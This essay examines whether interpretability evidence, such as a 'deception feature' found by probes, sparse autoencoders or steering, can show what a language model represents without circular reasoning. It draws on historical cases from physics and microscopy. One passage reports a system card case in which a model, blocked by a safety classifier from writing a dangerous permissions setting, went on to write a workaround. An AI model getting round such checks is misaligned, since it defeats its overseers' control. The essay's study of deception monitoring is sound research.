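# Can interpretability evidence show what an AI model represents without presupposing it?

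## What interpretability researchers claim to find inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing its internal workings. Developers design the training process, which sets the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Nobody writes down the procedure the finished model uses to answer a question, and in most cases nobody knows it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines the aim as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as monitoring a model for signs of dangerous behaviour.

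Interpretability researchers usually say their results show that a model contains features, has concepts or represents things. This language depends on several assumptions, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists: a network encodes the state of internal variables, or "features", in the numbers it computes; its layers combine these features into "circuits"; and the circuits carry out algorithms that a person could at least partly understand. The paper describes these as working assumptions and calls for theorists to formalise them. Until someone does, it matters how much of the evidence for features depends on them.

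### Activations, layers and directions

A language model turns text into numbers and passes the numbers through a series of stages, its layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and computes a new list from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, write the step as

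$$\mathbf{a}^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(\mathbf{a}^{(l-1)})$$

where $f^{(l)}$ is the calculation that layer $l$ performs and $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ is the activation: the list of numbers the network computes at that layer for one input. (In practice a language model computes one such list for every word or piece of a word.) A single position in the list corresponds, roughly, to one neuron.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research announcement from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes activations to the general public as long lists of numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts". Anyone with access to the model can check that activations are lists of numbers, but the claim that they encode thoughts needs an argument.

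Each of these lists can be treated as a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and several thousand fix a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, called the activation space. A direction in that space is another list of the same length, $\mathbf{v}$. Multiplying an activation by $\mathbf{v}$ position by position and adding up the products gives a score for how far the activation extends along that direction. In a network with only two neurons, the activation (5, 10) scores 3 + 8 = 11 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (10, −5) scores 6 − 4 = 2. The score depends on both neurons rather than on either one alone.

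### Why researchers posit features

Early work divided networks into individual neurons, the obvious units to study. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers found single neurons to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several kinds of thing. A high value on such a neuron therefore does not show which of them is present. Attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model, turned out to be polysemantic too.

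The leading explanation combines two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out as the basis for its study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. The more strongly a concept is present, the higher the score along its direction, and when several concepts are present, their directions add up. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

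A small example shows how this could work and where it fails. On a flat sheet, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, but three directions of length 1 can be drawn 120 degrees apart to stand for properties A, B and C. If only A is present, the activation lies along A's direction, and the scores for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A rule that ignores negative scores recovers the right answer. If A and B are both present, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the rule still picks out the right properties but at half their strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. The scheme therefore works only when few properties are present at a time, which is why the hypothesis requires features to be sparse, meaning inactive on most inputs. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for very many nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference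 between any two of them can be small.

Polysemantic neurons do not establish that a network uses superposition. Superposition would explain them, since each neuron would take part in many directions, but a network with no separable features could also have neurons that respond to many things. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong form of the linear hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, is false for some models. They add that it remains unclear whether superposition is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice.

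Researchers use three main kinds of method to look for features. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label that researchers choose from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, such as deleting, replacing or adding a direction; adding one is called "steering".

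The meaning of "feature" has shifted with the methods. Joshi and colleagues count four meanings in the literature: an individual neuron, a linear direction, an entry in an SAE's dictionary (now the dominant use) and a node in a circuit. They use a purely geometric definition, under which any subspace of the representation counts as a feature, and leave it to further evidence whether a given feature means anything. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" is also used both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation (the state that does the representing) and the second its content (what it represents). The argument depends on the internal sense, in which a feature is a proposed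 unit of a model's processing, usually a direction in activation space, and what it represents, if anything, is a separate question.

### Features as theoretical entities

Physicists infer that electrons exist because a theory that includes them accounts for their measurements, such as the bending of a beam in a magnetic field or a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber. Electrons are therefore theoretical entities, things that a theory posits and people know only by inference from what they can measure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists fields, genes and quarks as other examples. It also notes that the logical positivists, twentieth-century philosophers who wanted science to keep to observable relationships, were suspicious of commitments to such entities.

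A neural network looks at first like the opposite case. Its owner can read every parameter and every activation exactly, so it is tempting to conclude that nothing in it is unobserved. What the owner reads, however, is numbers. No number in the list marks one direction as a working part of the model and another as an arbitrary line through the space. The score along a direction is no help, because every direction yields a score, including one picked at random. Nor does it help that a set of directions reproduces the activations well. As Joshi and colleagues show for autoencoders in general, one can remix the internal coordinates, for instance by rotating them, undo the remixing at the output and get exactly the same reconstruction, so reconstruction alone cannot favour one set of coordinates over the other. (SAEs add a preference for sparsity, which narrows the choice without guaranteeing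 a single answer.)

So features are theoretical entities even though the measurements are perfect. Unlike the theory that posits electrons, the theory that posits features is still unsettled. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which defends the reality of features, likewise grants that it is not clear whether any test would show that a feature is real.

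### Four claims about a deception feature

Suppose researchers find a direction in the middle layers of a language model along which deceptive text scores high and honest text scores low. They call it the deception feature and propose monitoring it to catch the model deceiving its users. This example is close to actual practice. Templeton and colleagues reported features related to lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. Two years later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model) described using SAE features for a preset list of concepts, including deception, to flag suspicious episodes from training. Joshi and colleagues use the same example to ask whether a "deception feature" is something the model genuinely represents or a useful fiction that helps people predict and steer it. It helps to split that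 question into four, because a researcher who speaks of a deception feature may be claiming any of four things, each of which requires stronger evidence than the last.

The information claim is that one can tell from the activations whether an input is deceptive. It would be false if no way of reading the activations separated deceptive from honest inputs better than guessing. The claim can be true even if the model never uses the information, just as an audio recording carries information about the speaker's accent although the recorder does nothing with it.

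According to the unit claim, the feature is one of the model's own working parts and not an arbitrary way of dividing its activations. The claim would be false if the model's processing divided just as well along quite different lines, with no part that matched the deception direction. The direction could, for example, be a mixture. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, warns that deceptive features may be entangled with syntax or with the model's safety behaviour. Researchers disagree about how strong the unit claim has to be. Much of the field speaks of finding the true features of a network, but Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without ranking one level as the real one, and on this view a division of a network is justified by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction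 and intervention. A defender of the deception feature could accept that and stop claiming that the division is the only correct one, but would still have to show that it fits how the model works better than an arbitrary division does, and is not just convenient for the researcher.

The use claim is that the model's later computation depends on the feature. It would be false if the later layers computed the same results whatever value the feature took. A deception monitor doesn't need this claim if a reliable correlation is enough, but anyone who hopes to make a model honest by suppressing the feature relies on it.

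The last claim, the content claim, is that the feature represents deception. It would be false if the feature represented something else that merely accompanied deception in the researchers' material, such as false statements or talk of secrets. The choice of material therefore matters. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), which searched for deception features in a small model of 82 million parameters, defined deception as deliberately giving a factually incorrect answer to a prompt that requires a false statement. It used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to write 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements, and trained SAEs on the smaller model's activations for both sets. A feature that separates the two sets might track falsehood, compliance with a request for falsehood, or a habit of style in GPT-4's false statements. None of these meets the usual philosophical definition of deception, which Williams and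 colleagues give as intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. Jokes, fiction and honest mistakes, for example, can all contain falsehoods without being deception in this sense.

Even if a feature did have deception as its topic, its activity would not show what the model represents about deception. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and that a represented statement could be a goal, a belief or a mere supposition. A deception feature might likewise be active because the model is deceiving someone, because it suspects that the user is, or because the conversation is about a spy novel. Templeton and colleagues also warned, in presenting their own results, that knowing about lies, being capable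 of lying and actually lying are different things.

### From a reading to a state of mind

Researchers often make the four claims together in published work. Williams and colleagues discuss an early example, a 2023 paper in which Azaria and Mitchell presented evidence that a probe could decode from a model's activations whether a statement was true. This evidence supports an information claim about truth. The paper describes the project as extracting the model's "internal belief", and its title is "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Knowing that one is lying requires having a belief about the facts and asserting something that contradicts it, and it is highly controversial whether language models have beliefs or make assertions at all. The title therefore makes a demanding content claim, while the probe result alone establishes neither the unit claim nor the use claim.

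The Mythos Preview system card contains a more recent and more careful example. A safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. Anthropic reports that a "policy violation" feature was active when the model first tried to include the setting and again when it acknowledged the block, "suggesting genuine recognition that the action was disallowed". Anthropic is inferring an act of recognition from a score in an SAE dictionary. The activation during the acknowledgement is ambiguous evidence, because a feature that responds to any talk of rules and blocks would also be active there. Anthropic partly addresses this by reporting that related features were active as the model went on to write a workaround, although the text mentioned neither concealment nor violations. It also says that the features track the circumvention of a check and do not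 show that the model thinks circumvention is wrong. Even this limited reading depends on the label "policy violation" being correct, which is itself a claim about what the feature represents.

These labels deserve some suspicion because researchers commonly choose them by looking at the inputs on which a feature is most active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the 2024 study, objects that the study's "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues partly agree. They report that the strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to other landmarks and tourist attractions.

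To estimate how common such overreach is, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with what each claim's method could establish. About half of the claims could be read as saying more than the evidence supported, often because of a verb such as "encodes". The figure depends on how one reads such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues blame the field's young vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. Even so, a reader cannot tell from the word "feature" which of the four claims a paper has tested.

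Better wording would fix only part of this problem, because the methods also rely on assumptions. To train a probe for deception, a researcher must first decide to look for deception and choose which texts count as examples of it. An SAE can only describe activations as sparse sums of directions, whether or not the network is organized that way. A researcher who steers a model must first choose which direction to add. Can researchers support any of the four claims with evidence that does not already assume it?

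## How evidence for an unobserved entity becomes circular

Evidence can rest on an assumption and still be good evidence. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature with a mercury thermometer sees only the height of a column of mercury. To read that height as a temperature, she has to assume, knowingly or not, that mercury expands steadily as it warms and that the thermometer has had time to warm up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) uses thermometer readings to explain theory-laden evidence, which is evidence that would lose its value if some theoretical claim behind it were false. All evidence is theory-laden in this sense, including everything researchers learn about the inside of a language model.

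The physicist Pierre Duhem argued at the start of the twentieth century that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because the prediction always depends on other hypotheses. Norwood Hanson and Thomas Kuhn later extended the idea to perception. Kuhn pointed to an experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. People reported an ordinary red one and described the card correctly only after repeated showings. Kuhn concluded that scientists with different theories might see different things when they look at the same experiment.

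Scientists can often correct such effects. The Encyclopedia gives the case of Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier, who disagreed about what happens when things burn. Priestley taught Lavoisier a test in which one adds a gas to a sample over water and notes how far the water level changes. Both reported the same water levels, although Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, and Lavoisier came to think it measured oxygen.

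Evidence for an entity becomes circular when the results, or researchers' interpretation of them, would have been the same even if the entity did not exist. This can happen because the test is positive either way, because researchers define the entity as whatever their instrument detects, or because they blame the instrument whenever a test fails.

### A test that comes out positive in either case

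The physicists Rutherford and Pettersson both investigated whether certain elements give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. In each laboratory, observers watched a screen for the faint flashes that particles make when they hit it. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes from silicon and some other elements, but Rutherford's did not. James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford's, visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated between the normal set-up and one in which no particle could reach the screen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the assistants reported flashes at close to the same rate in both conditions. Their counts, however high, therefore gave no reason to believe that these elements gave off particles.

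Probability theory makes the fault precise. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of getting that result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can then be written as

$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

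where the odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Suppose a researcher assigns a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a model has a deception feature, which gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Her method gives a positive result 90% of the time when the feature exists. If it also gives one 90% of the time when the feature doesn't exist, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a positive result leaves the probability at 0.2. If it gives one only 30% of the time when the feature doesn't exist, the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a positive result raises the odds to 0.75 and the probability to 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. The method detects real features equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from its false positive rate.

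The better method can also produce evidence against the claim. It gives a negative result 10% of the time if the feature exists and 70% of the time if it does not. That is a likelihood ratio of 1/7, so a negative result lowers the probability that the feature exists from 0.2 to about 0.03. A negative result from the worse method, like a positive one, leaves the probability at 0.2.

Researchers can easily run the worse kind of test on a language model. For example, they can look for a deception feature by averaging the model's activations over a set of deceptive texts and subtracting the average over a set of honest texts. The result is a direction unless the two averages are identical in every one of several thousand positions. Sorting the texts by coin toss would also produce a direction. Finding a "deception direction" this way therefore has a likelihood ratio of essentially 1 for all four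 claims about the feature.

The researcher gets better evidence by checking whether the direction separates texts she did not use to compute it, since a direction from a coin toss would usually do no better than chance. But the ratio must be calculated separately for each claim. Success on these texts can be strong evidence for the information claim but weak evidence for the unit claim, because a network could carry the information without having a part that matches the direction.

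In practice, the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of getting the same evidence if the entity is absent, is the harder number to get. Chadwick got it by blocking the particles. Interpretability researchers need an equivalent control, such as running the method on a network with random weights. Readers can't calculate the ratio from a paper that reports only how often its method succeeds.

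### Defining the entity as whatever the instrument detects

Early thermometers clearly responded to heat, so a check like Chadwick's would not have revealed their problem, which was that thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book of that name by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang, gives figures for mercury, alcohol and water. All three thermometers read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water because their makers marked the scales at those points, but when the mercury thermometer read 25, the alcohol one read 22 and the water one read 5.

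Chang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). Someone wants to measure a quantity X, here temperature, but cannot observe it directly and infers it from something observable, Y, such as the height of a liquid. The inference requires a law that gives X for each value of Y. Discovering or testing that law by experiment would require comparing values of Y with values of X, which nobody has yet. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) describes the same circle for gases, where knowing that a gas expands in the right way requires a trustworthy thermometer, and knowing which thermometer to trust requires knowing which substance expands in the right way.

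In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get around the problem by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the mixture's temperature. On his scale, which had 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, a mixture calculated to be at 40 degrees read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best of them. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton objected in 1808 that the mixtures were of little use until that assumption had been settled, and one obvious way to settle it would require a thermometer.

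Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, not whether any of them gave the true temperature. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made with another read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees up to 340 degrees.

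This result could have gone the other way, so it was evidence, but only for a limited claim. If air expanded unevenly with temperature, two air thermometers would share the error and still agree. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that air expands evenly, but much stronger evidence that the readings follow one definite quantity. Regnault also found that a thermometer filled with a different gas diverged from the air thermometer, by almost three degrees at 320 degrees, so the choice of gas mattered. Even the limited claim assumed what Chang calls the principle of single value, which is that a real property has no more than one value in a given situation. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify this principle.

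A deception feature presents a similar problem. Researchers want to know how strongly the model represents deception, but they observe a score along a direction. They know whether a text is deceptive because they wrote or labelled it, so they can test whether the activations carry that information, but they cannot look up what the model represents. Oh (2024) remarks in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that interpretability researchers rarely have a known correct answer to check an explanation against.

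One way to avoid the circularity is to define a quantity by the instrument that measures it. This follows operationalism, the view proposed by the physicist Percy Bridgman in 1927 that by a concept we mean "nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, the mercury, alcohol and water thermometers measure different quantities, so their differing readings do not conflict. Similarly, a researcher could define "deception feature" as the entry in a particular SAE's dictionary that is most active on deceptive text. The field's most common use of "feature" is already close to this.

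On that definition, the model has a deception feature as soon as someone has trained the SAE and ranked its entries. The likelihood ratio divides by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, so it is undefined when the definition leaves no case in which the claim is false. If a second SAE yielded a quite different direction, that direction would also count as a deception feature, so it would not be evidence against the first.

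The definition is harmless as long as everyone uses the term only as defined. The reasoning becomes circular when a researcher establishes the feature by definition and then draws conclusions the definition does not support, for example that the model will be honest once the feature is suppressed, or that it is not deceiving anyone while the feature is inactive. Those conclusions depend on how the model works, which cannot be established by naming an SAE entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a milder reading of definitions like Bridgman's that avoids this problem, in which scientists can treat such a definition as a working rule for applying a concept and change the rule when they find evidence against it.

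### Blaming the instrument for every failed test

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, faint disturbances that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar in a vacuum, with crystals attached that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. Other things can also make a bar vibrate, so Weber looked for peaks that occurred at the same time in two bars in different places. He claimed about seven a day, according to Feiten's course handout, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, puts the rate at about a thousand times what physicists expected from general relativity. Six other groups looked for the waves and found none. Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics agreed with him about five of them.

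The sociologist Harry Collins, who began fieldwork among these physicists in 1972, argued that the failed replications could not settle the matter by themselves. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) restates his reasoning that experimenting is a skill nobody can write down completely, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done an experiment properly is to look at the result. The right result for a gravitational-wave detector depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. Finding that out requires a good detector, but one can't tell whether a detector is good without knowing whether there are waves for it to find. Collins named this problem the experimenters' regress.

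The regress gave Weber several ways to defend his claim. If another group's bar was sensitive to different frequencies and detected nothing, one could infer that the waves occur only in Weber's range. Weber also suggested that the bar might store energy that a passing wave could release, making the detector more sensitive than calculated. When his critics' method of data analysis proved better than his at finding short pulses, he concluded that the real waves came in longer pulses. Each defence changes the description of the waves or the bar to preserve the claim that the detector worked.

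Franklin thinks the evidence against Weber was nevertheless much stronger than the regress makes it sound. Weber once reported coincidences between two detectors in data recorded four hours apart. No wave could have produced them, so his analysis could detect waves where there were none. His critics had tried his preferred analysis on their own data and still found nothing. They had also fed artificial pulses into their detectors to check that these would show up. The physicist Ronald Drever and his collaborators tested the idea about stored energy by feeding their bar pulses too weak to register for two months, and none became detectable.

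By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins holds that it took more than negative results: certain scientists worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments had been competent. Collins has also denied ever arguing that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Feiten's handout notes a gap in his case, since the fact that physicists also judged each other by reputation and personality does not show that they had no scientific grounds. Franklin's reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* is that the gravitational-wave dispute was not at all typical of physics. It may be a better guide to interpretability, where, as with gravitational waves in 1970, researchers cannot yet judge a method by whether it finds what everyone knows to be there. (Physicists can do this now. Collins says that since the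 detection of 2015 they can judge the competence of an experiment by its outcome.)

Suppose researchers suppress the deception feature and the model still deceives people. They might say that they suppressed it too weakly or in the wrong layer, that the SAE had split the feature into several entries and they found only one, or that another part of the model took over. Any of these could be true. But if the researchers would have taken a drop in deception as proof that the model uses the feature, and they take no drop as proof that they need a better intervention, then the experiment could not have counted against the claim that the model uses it.

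The researcher in the earlier example had a method that misses 10% of real features, so her calculation already includes the possibility that the method failed. Finding nothing still lowers the probability that the feature exists from 0.2 to about 0.03. If she blames the method and stays at 0.2, she is treating a failure she thought unlikely as if it were certain.

She weakens the evidence just as much if she keeps changing the settings until the method finds something. Suppose she is willing to try up to ten times, and that errors on different tries are independent. If the deception feature exists, she is almost certain to find it. If it does not, the chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The likelihood ratio of a positive result therefore falls from 3 to about 1.03, and the probability that the feature exists rises from 0.2 to only about 0.205. A reader who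 sees only the successful run would calculate 0.43.

Researchers can still blame an instrument, since instruments do fail, but that explanation needs its own test, like the one Drever applied to Weber's stored-energy explanation. If the intervention was too weak, a stronger one should reduce the deception. If another part of the model took over, suppressing both parts should reduce it. If the explanation fails its test, researchers must reject it and count the negative result.

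### The objection that all testing is circular

A holist, following Duhem, could reply that the distinction between harmless and circular assumptions fails. A hypothesis H predicts a result only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the instruments, so when the prediction fails, logic shows only that H or at least one of those assumptions is false. One can always keep H and give up an auxiliary assumption instead. If so, Weber did only what other scientists do, and every test presupposes much of what it is supposed to test.

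The holist is right about the logic. The usual reply is that whether a test assumes the theory matters less than whether the assumption guarantees the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher James Woodward on Robert Millikan, who measured the electric charge on oil drops. Millikan assumed that charge comes in equal units, and he designed and described his experiment accordingly. He could still have measured charges with no common unit, and those data would have refuted his assumption.

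Millikan's notebooks also show how such an experiment can go wrong. In 1912, he wrote "Publish" beside the data from one drop, then calculated a charge that did not fit his other values, wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out without explaining why. His apparatus could produce results that counted against him, but he kept this one from doing so by omitting it.

An even clearer example is an experiment whose result went against its own assumption. Albert Michelson built his apparatus to measure the speed of the Earth through the aether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light, so the design assumed that the aether existed. It sent light along two arms at right angles, and as the apparatus turned, the Earth's motion through the aether should have shifted the pattern the light produced. The expected shift did not appear, and physicists came to regard the experiment as evidence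 against the aether. Some of them tried to save the aether by supposing that the arms contract in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the shift. In effect they blamed the instrument, but Edward Morley and Dayton Miller then ran an experiment to test the contraction.

The reply only partly resolves the holist's difficulty, because people can still disagree about whether a result went against a claim, as Weber and his critics did. But it makes the disagreement more definite, because researchers can write down before an experiment which results they would accept as evidence against a deception feature, and others can check afterwards whether they kept to that.

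*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the whole field depends on the assumption that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it learns to handle new cases. The paper calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. No single experiment can refute the principle, because a researcher who finds no understandable algorithm can always hope for better tools. The paper therefore presents it as a conjecture, but requires explanations of particular networks to be falsifiable. The claim that a certain model has a deception feature is one of these particular explanations. It can be false even if the principle is true, so optimism about the field is no reason to protect it from contrary evidence.

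Some writers have claimed that machine learning lets scientists find patterns in data without theory. Oh reports that Andrews rejected this claim in 2023, arguing that researchers always rely on theory to decide what to investigate and what to measure. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) find both positions too simple. They argue that scientists can build a machine-learning model with little help from the theory of the field they are studying, but need that theory to use and interpret the model.

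Termine and colleagues are writing about sciences such as physics and biology, but their distinction fits SAEs well. Training an SAE requires no theory of deception, because nobody has to mark which texts are deceptive. Researchers need that theory later, when they label an entry "deception". But the training already relies on a theory of features, since it can find only sparse sums of directions. Andrews's argument therefore implies that researchers cannot escape the question of circularity by choosing a method that needs no labels.

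Interpretability results can depend on theoretical assumptions without being circular. The 2015 detection of gravitational waves depended on theory at least as heavily as Weber's earlier claims, which physicists rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how physicists interpret the detectors' signals using models based on general relativity, under conditions where that theory has not been extensively tested. They also check whether the early and late parts of a signal give consistent values, which could reveal that the theory is wrong. Since both claims depended on theory, that dependence cannot explain why physicists accepted one and rejected the other. Likewise, a critic who dismisses the evidence for a deception feature as circular has to show how the method's assumption that features exist would have produced the same result in a model without that feature.

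## What makes further evidence independent

In the earlier example, one positive result raised the researcher's probability that a deception feature exists from 0.2 to about 0.43. Repeating the test on the same texts would give the same result whether or not the feature exists, so she would learn nothing from it. She needs another method whose mistakes have different causes.

Suppose she finds one that has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it. The chance that both are positive is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when the feature exists and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25 and the probability to about 0.69. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) gives the general rule that likelihood ratios multiply if, once you know whether the claim is true, knowing one result doesn't help you predict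 the other.

If the new method merely copies the old one, two positive results are exactly as probable as one, and the probability stays at about 0.43. There are also cases in between. If the new method copies the old one half of the time and works independently the other half, then

$$P(\text{both positive} \mid \text{feature}) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.855$$

$$P(\text{both positive} \mid \text{no feature}) = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.195$$

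The ratio is about 4.4 and the probability about 0.52. A paper reporting that "two methods agree" could describe any of these cases, and the reader's probability should be 0.69, 0.52 or 0.43 depending on the case. Philosophers of science have proposed several ways to tell which case applies.

### The same bodies under two microscopes

In *Microscopes*, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes an experiment he saw when he first worked in a laboratory. A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. The dots might play a part in the biology of blood, or they might be artifacts of the microscope. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts.

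Skaer fixed slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them through an electron microscope. He then stained the slices that had the most striking arrangements of dots and photographed them again through a fluorescence microscope. He used the letters to match pictures of the same piece of cell. The dots were in the same places in both pictures, and within five minutes Skaer knew he had been wrong.

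An electron microscope forms its image from electrons that pass through the specimen, and a fluorescence microscope from light that the stain gives off. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two such unrelated processes kept producing the same arrangement of dots when no bodies were there. His argument concerns the denominator in the calculation, the chance of agreement if the entity is absent. That chance was 9% for the researcher's two independent yes-or-no tests, and it is far smaller for a pattern of dots. Similarly, two methods that rank the same hundred texts in nearly the same order provide stronger evidence than two that merely both yield "a deception feature".

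Skaer's microscopes did have something in common, since both looked at the same slices. If slicing had damaged the platelets and left clumps in them, both pictures would have shown the clumps. Hacking's conclusion is suitably narrow: the bodies are not an artifact of the electron microscope. He also stresses that nobody needed to know what the bodies were. "Dense body" just means something that shows up under an electron microscope without staining, and it takes biochemistry to find out more. Agreement of this kind could support the claim that a model has some definite feature while leaving it open whether the feature represents deception. (Hacking's better-known argument for believing in entities that experimenters can manipulate is a separate one.)

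Hacking denies that this confidence comes from a theory of the instrument. Chemists used a field emission microscope to make pictures of ring-shaped molecules, and they trusted the pictures even as their explanation changed from something like shadows to an effect of diffraction. They relied on practice in telling artifacts from real structure, which microscopists took a long time to acquire. In the 1860s, microscopists were still debating whether certain globules were part of living tissue or artifacts of the microscope, as they turned out to be.

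### Thirteen routes to one number

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen. The French physicist Jean Perrin used it in the early twentieth century to argue that atoms and molecules exist. Coko recounts in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories* that Perrin's argument drew on thirteen experimental procedures for finding N. Three came from his own work on Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. He measured how the grains were distributed by height, how far they wandered and how much they rotated.

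Another route goes through electricity. If every ion of hydrogen carries the same charge e, then the total charge F carried by N of them is

$$N e = F$$

Chemists can measure F by passing a current through a compound until a standard amount of it has decomposed. With modern values, N is 96,485 coulombs divided by 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, or about 6.02 × 10²³. This procedure does not involve watching grains in a liquid. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Stegenga and Menon quote, thought that such agreement "would be miraculous" if matter were not made of molecules and atoms.

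The routes nevertheless shared some theory. In his Nobel lecture, *Jean Baptiste Perrin*, Perrin said he based his research on Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. To draw conclusions about invisible molecules from visible grains, he also had to assume that a grain behaves like a very large molecule. He admitted that nobody could assert this "without hesitation", but thought it plausible enough to explore.

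Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, reads the episode differently because of this dependence. Timing a grain's movements counts as measuring N only if one already applies the kinetic theory, which treats gases and liquids as molecules in motion. On his account, Perrin completed what van Fraassen calls the theory's empirical grounding, meaning that scientists could now measure every important quantity in the theory, and different measurements of the same quantity gave the same value. Van Fraassen doubts that this proved the theory true. Perrin modeled molecules as perfectly hard, perfectly elastic balls, and physicists already had results that did not fit this model.

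The agreement was still an achievement, because using the theory to interpret measurements did not guarantee that they would agree. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and could not get consistent atomic weights from them. By 1836 he said he would erase the word "atom" from science if he had his way. Later, the simplest kinetic model predicted a ratio of 1.67 between two measurable heat capacities of a gas, but experiments gave 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell concluded in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

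A realist can grant all this and still ask why thirteen procedures should agree if there are no molecules. Van Fraassen thinks realists and empiricists like himself disagree about the aim of science, so another measurement of N would not settle the dispute. The difference matters in practice for a deception feature, because grounding is enough for a score that comes out the same however it is measured, but not for the realist claim that the feature is one of the model's working parts. Anyone who makes that claim also needs a reason to prefer it to other explanations of the agreement.

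### Testing the instrument on a known signal

Physicists can test a detector on a known signal, as Weber's critics did with their artificial pulses. Allan Franklin calls this calibration. It lets them avoid Collins's regress because they can judge the detector by a signal they made themselves instead of the disputed one.

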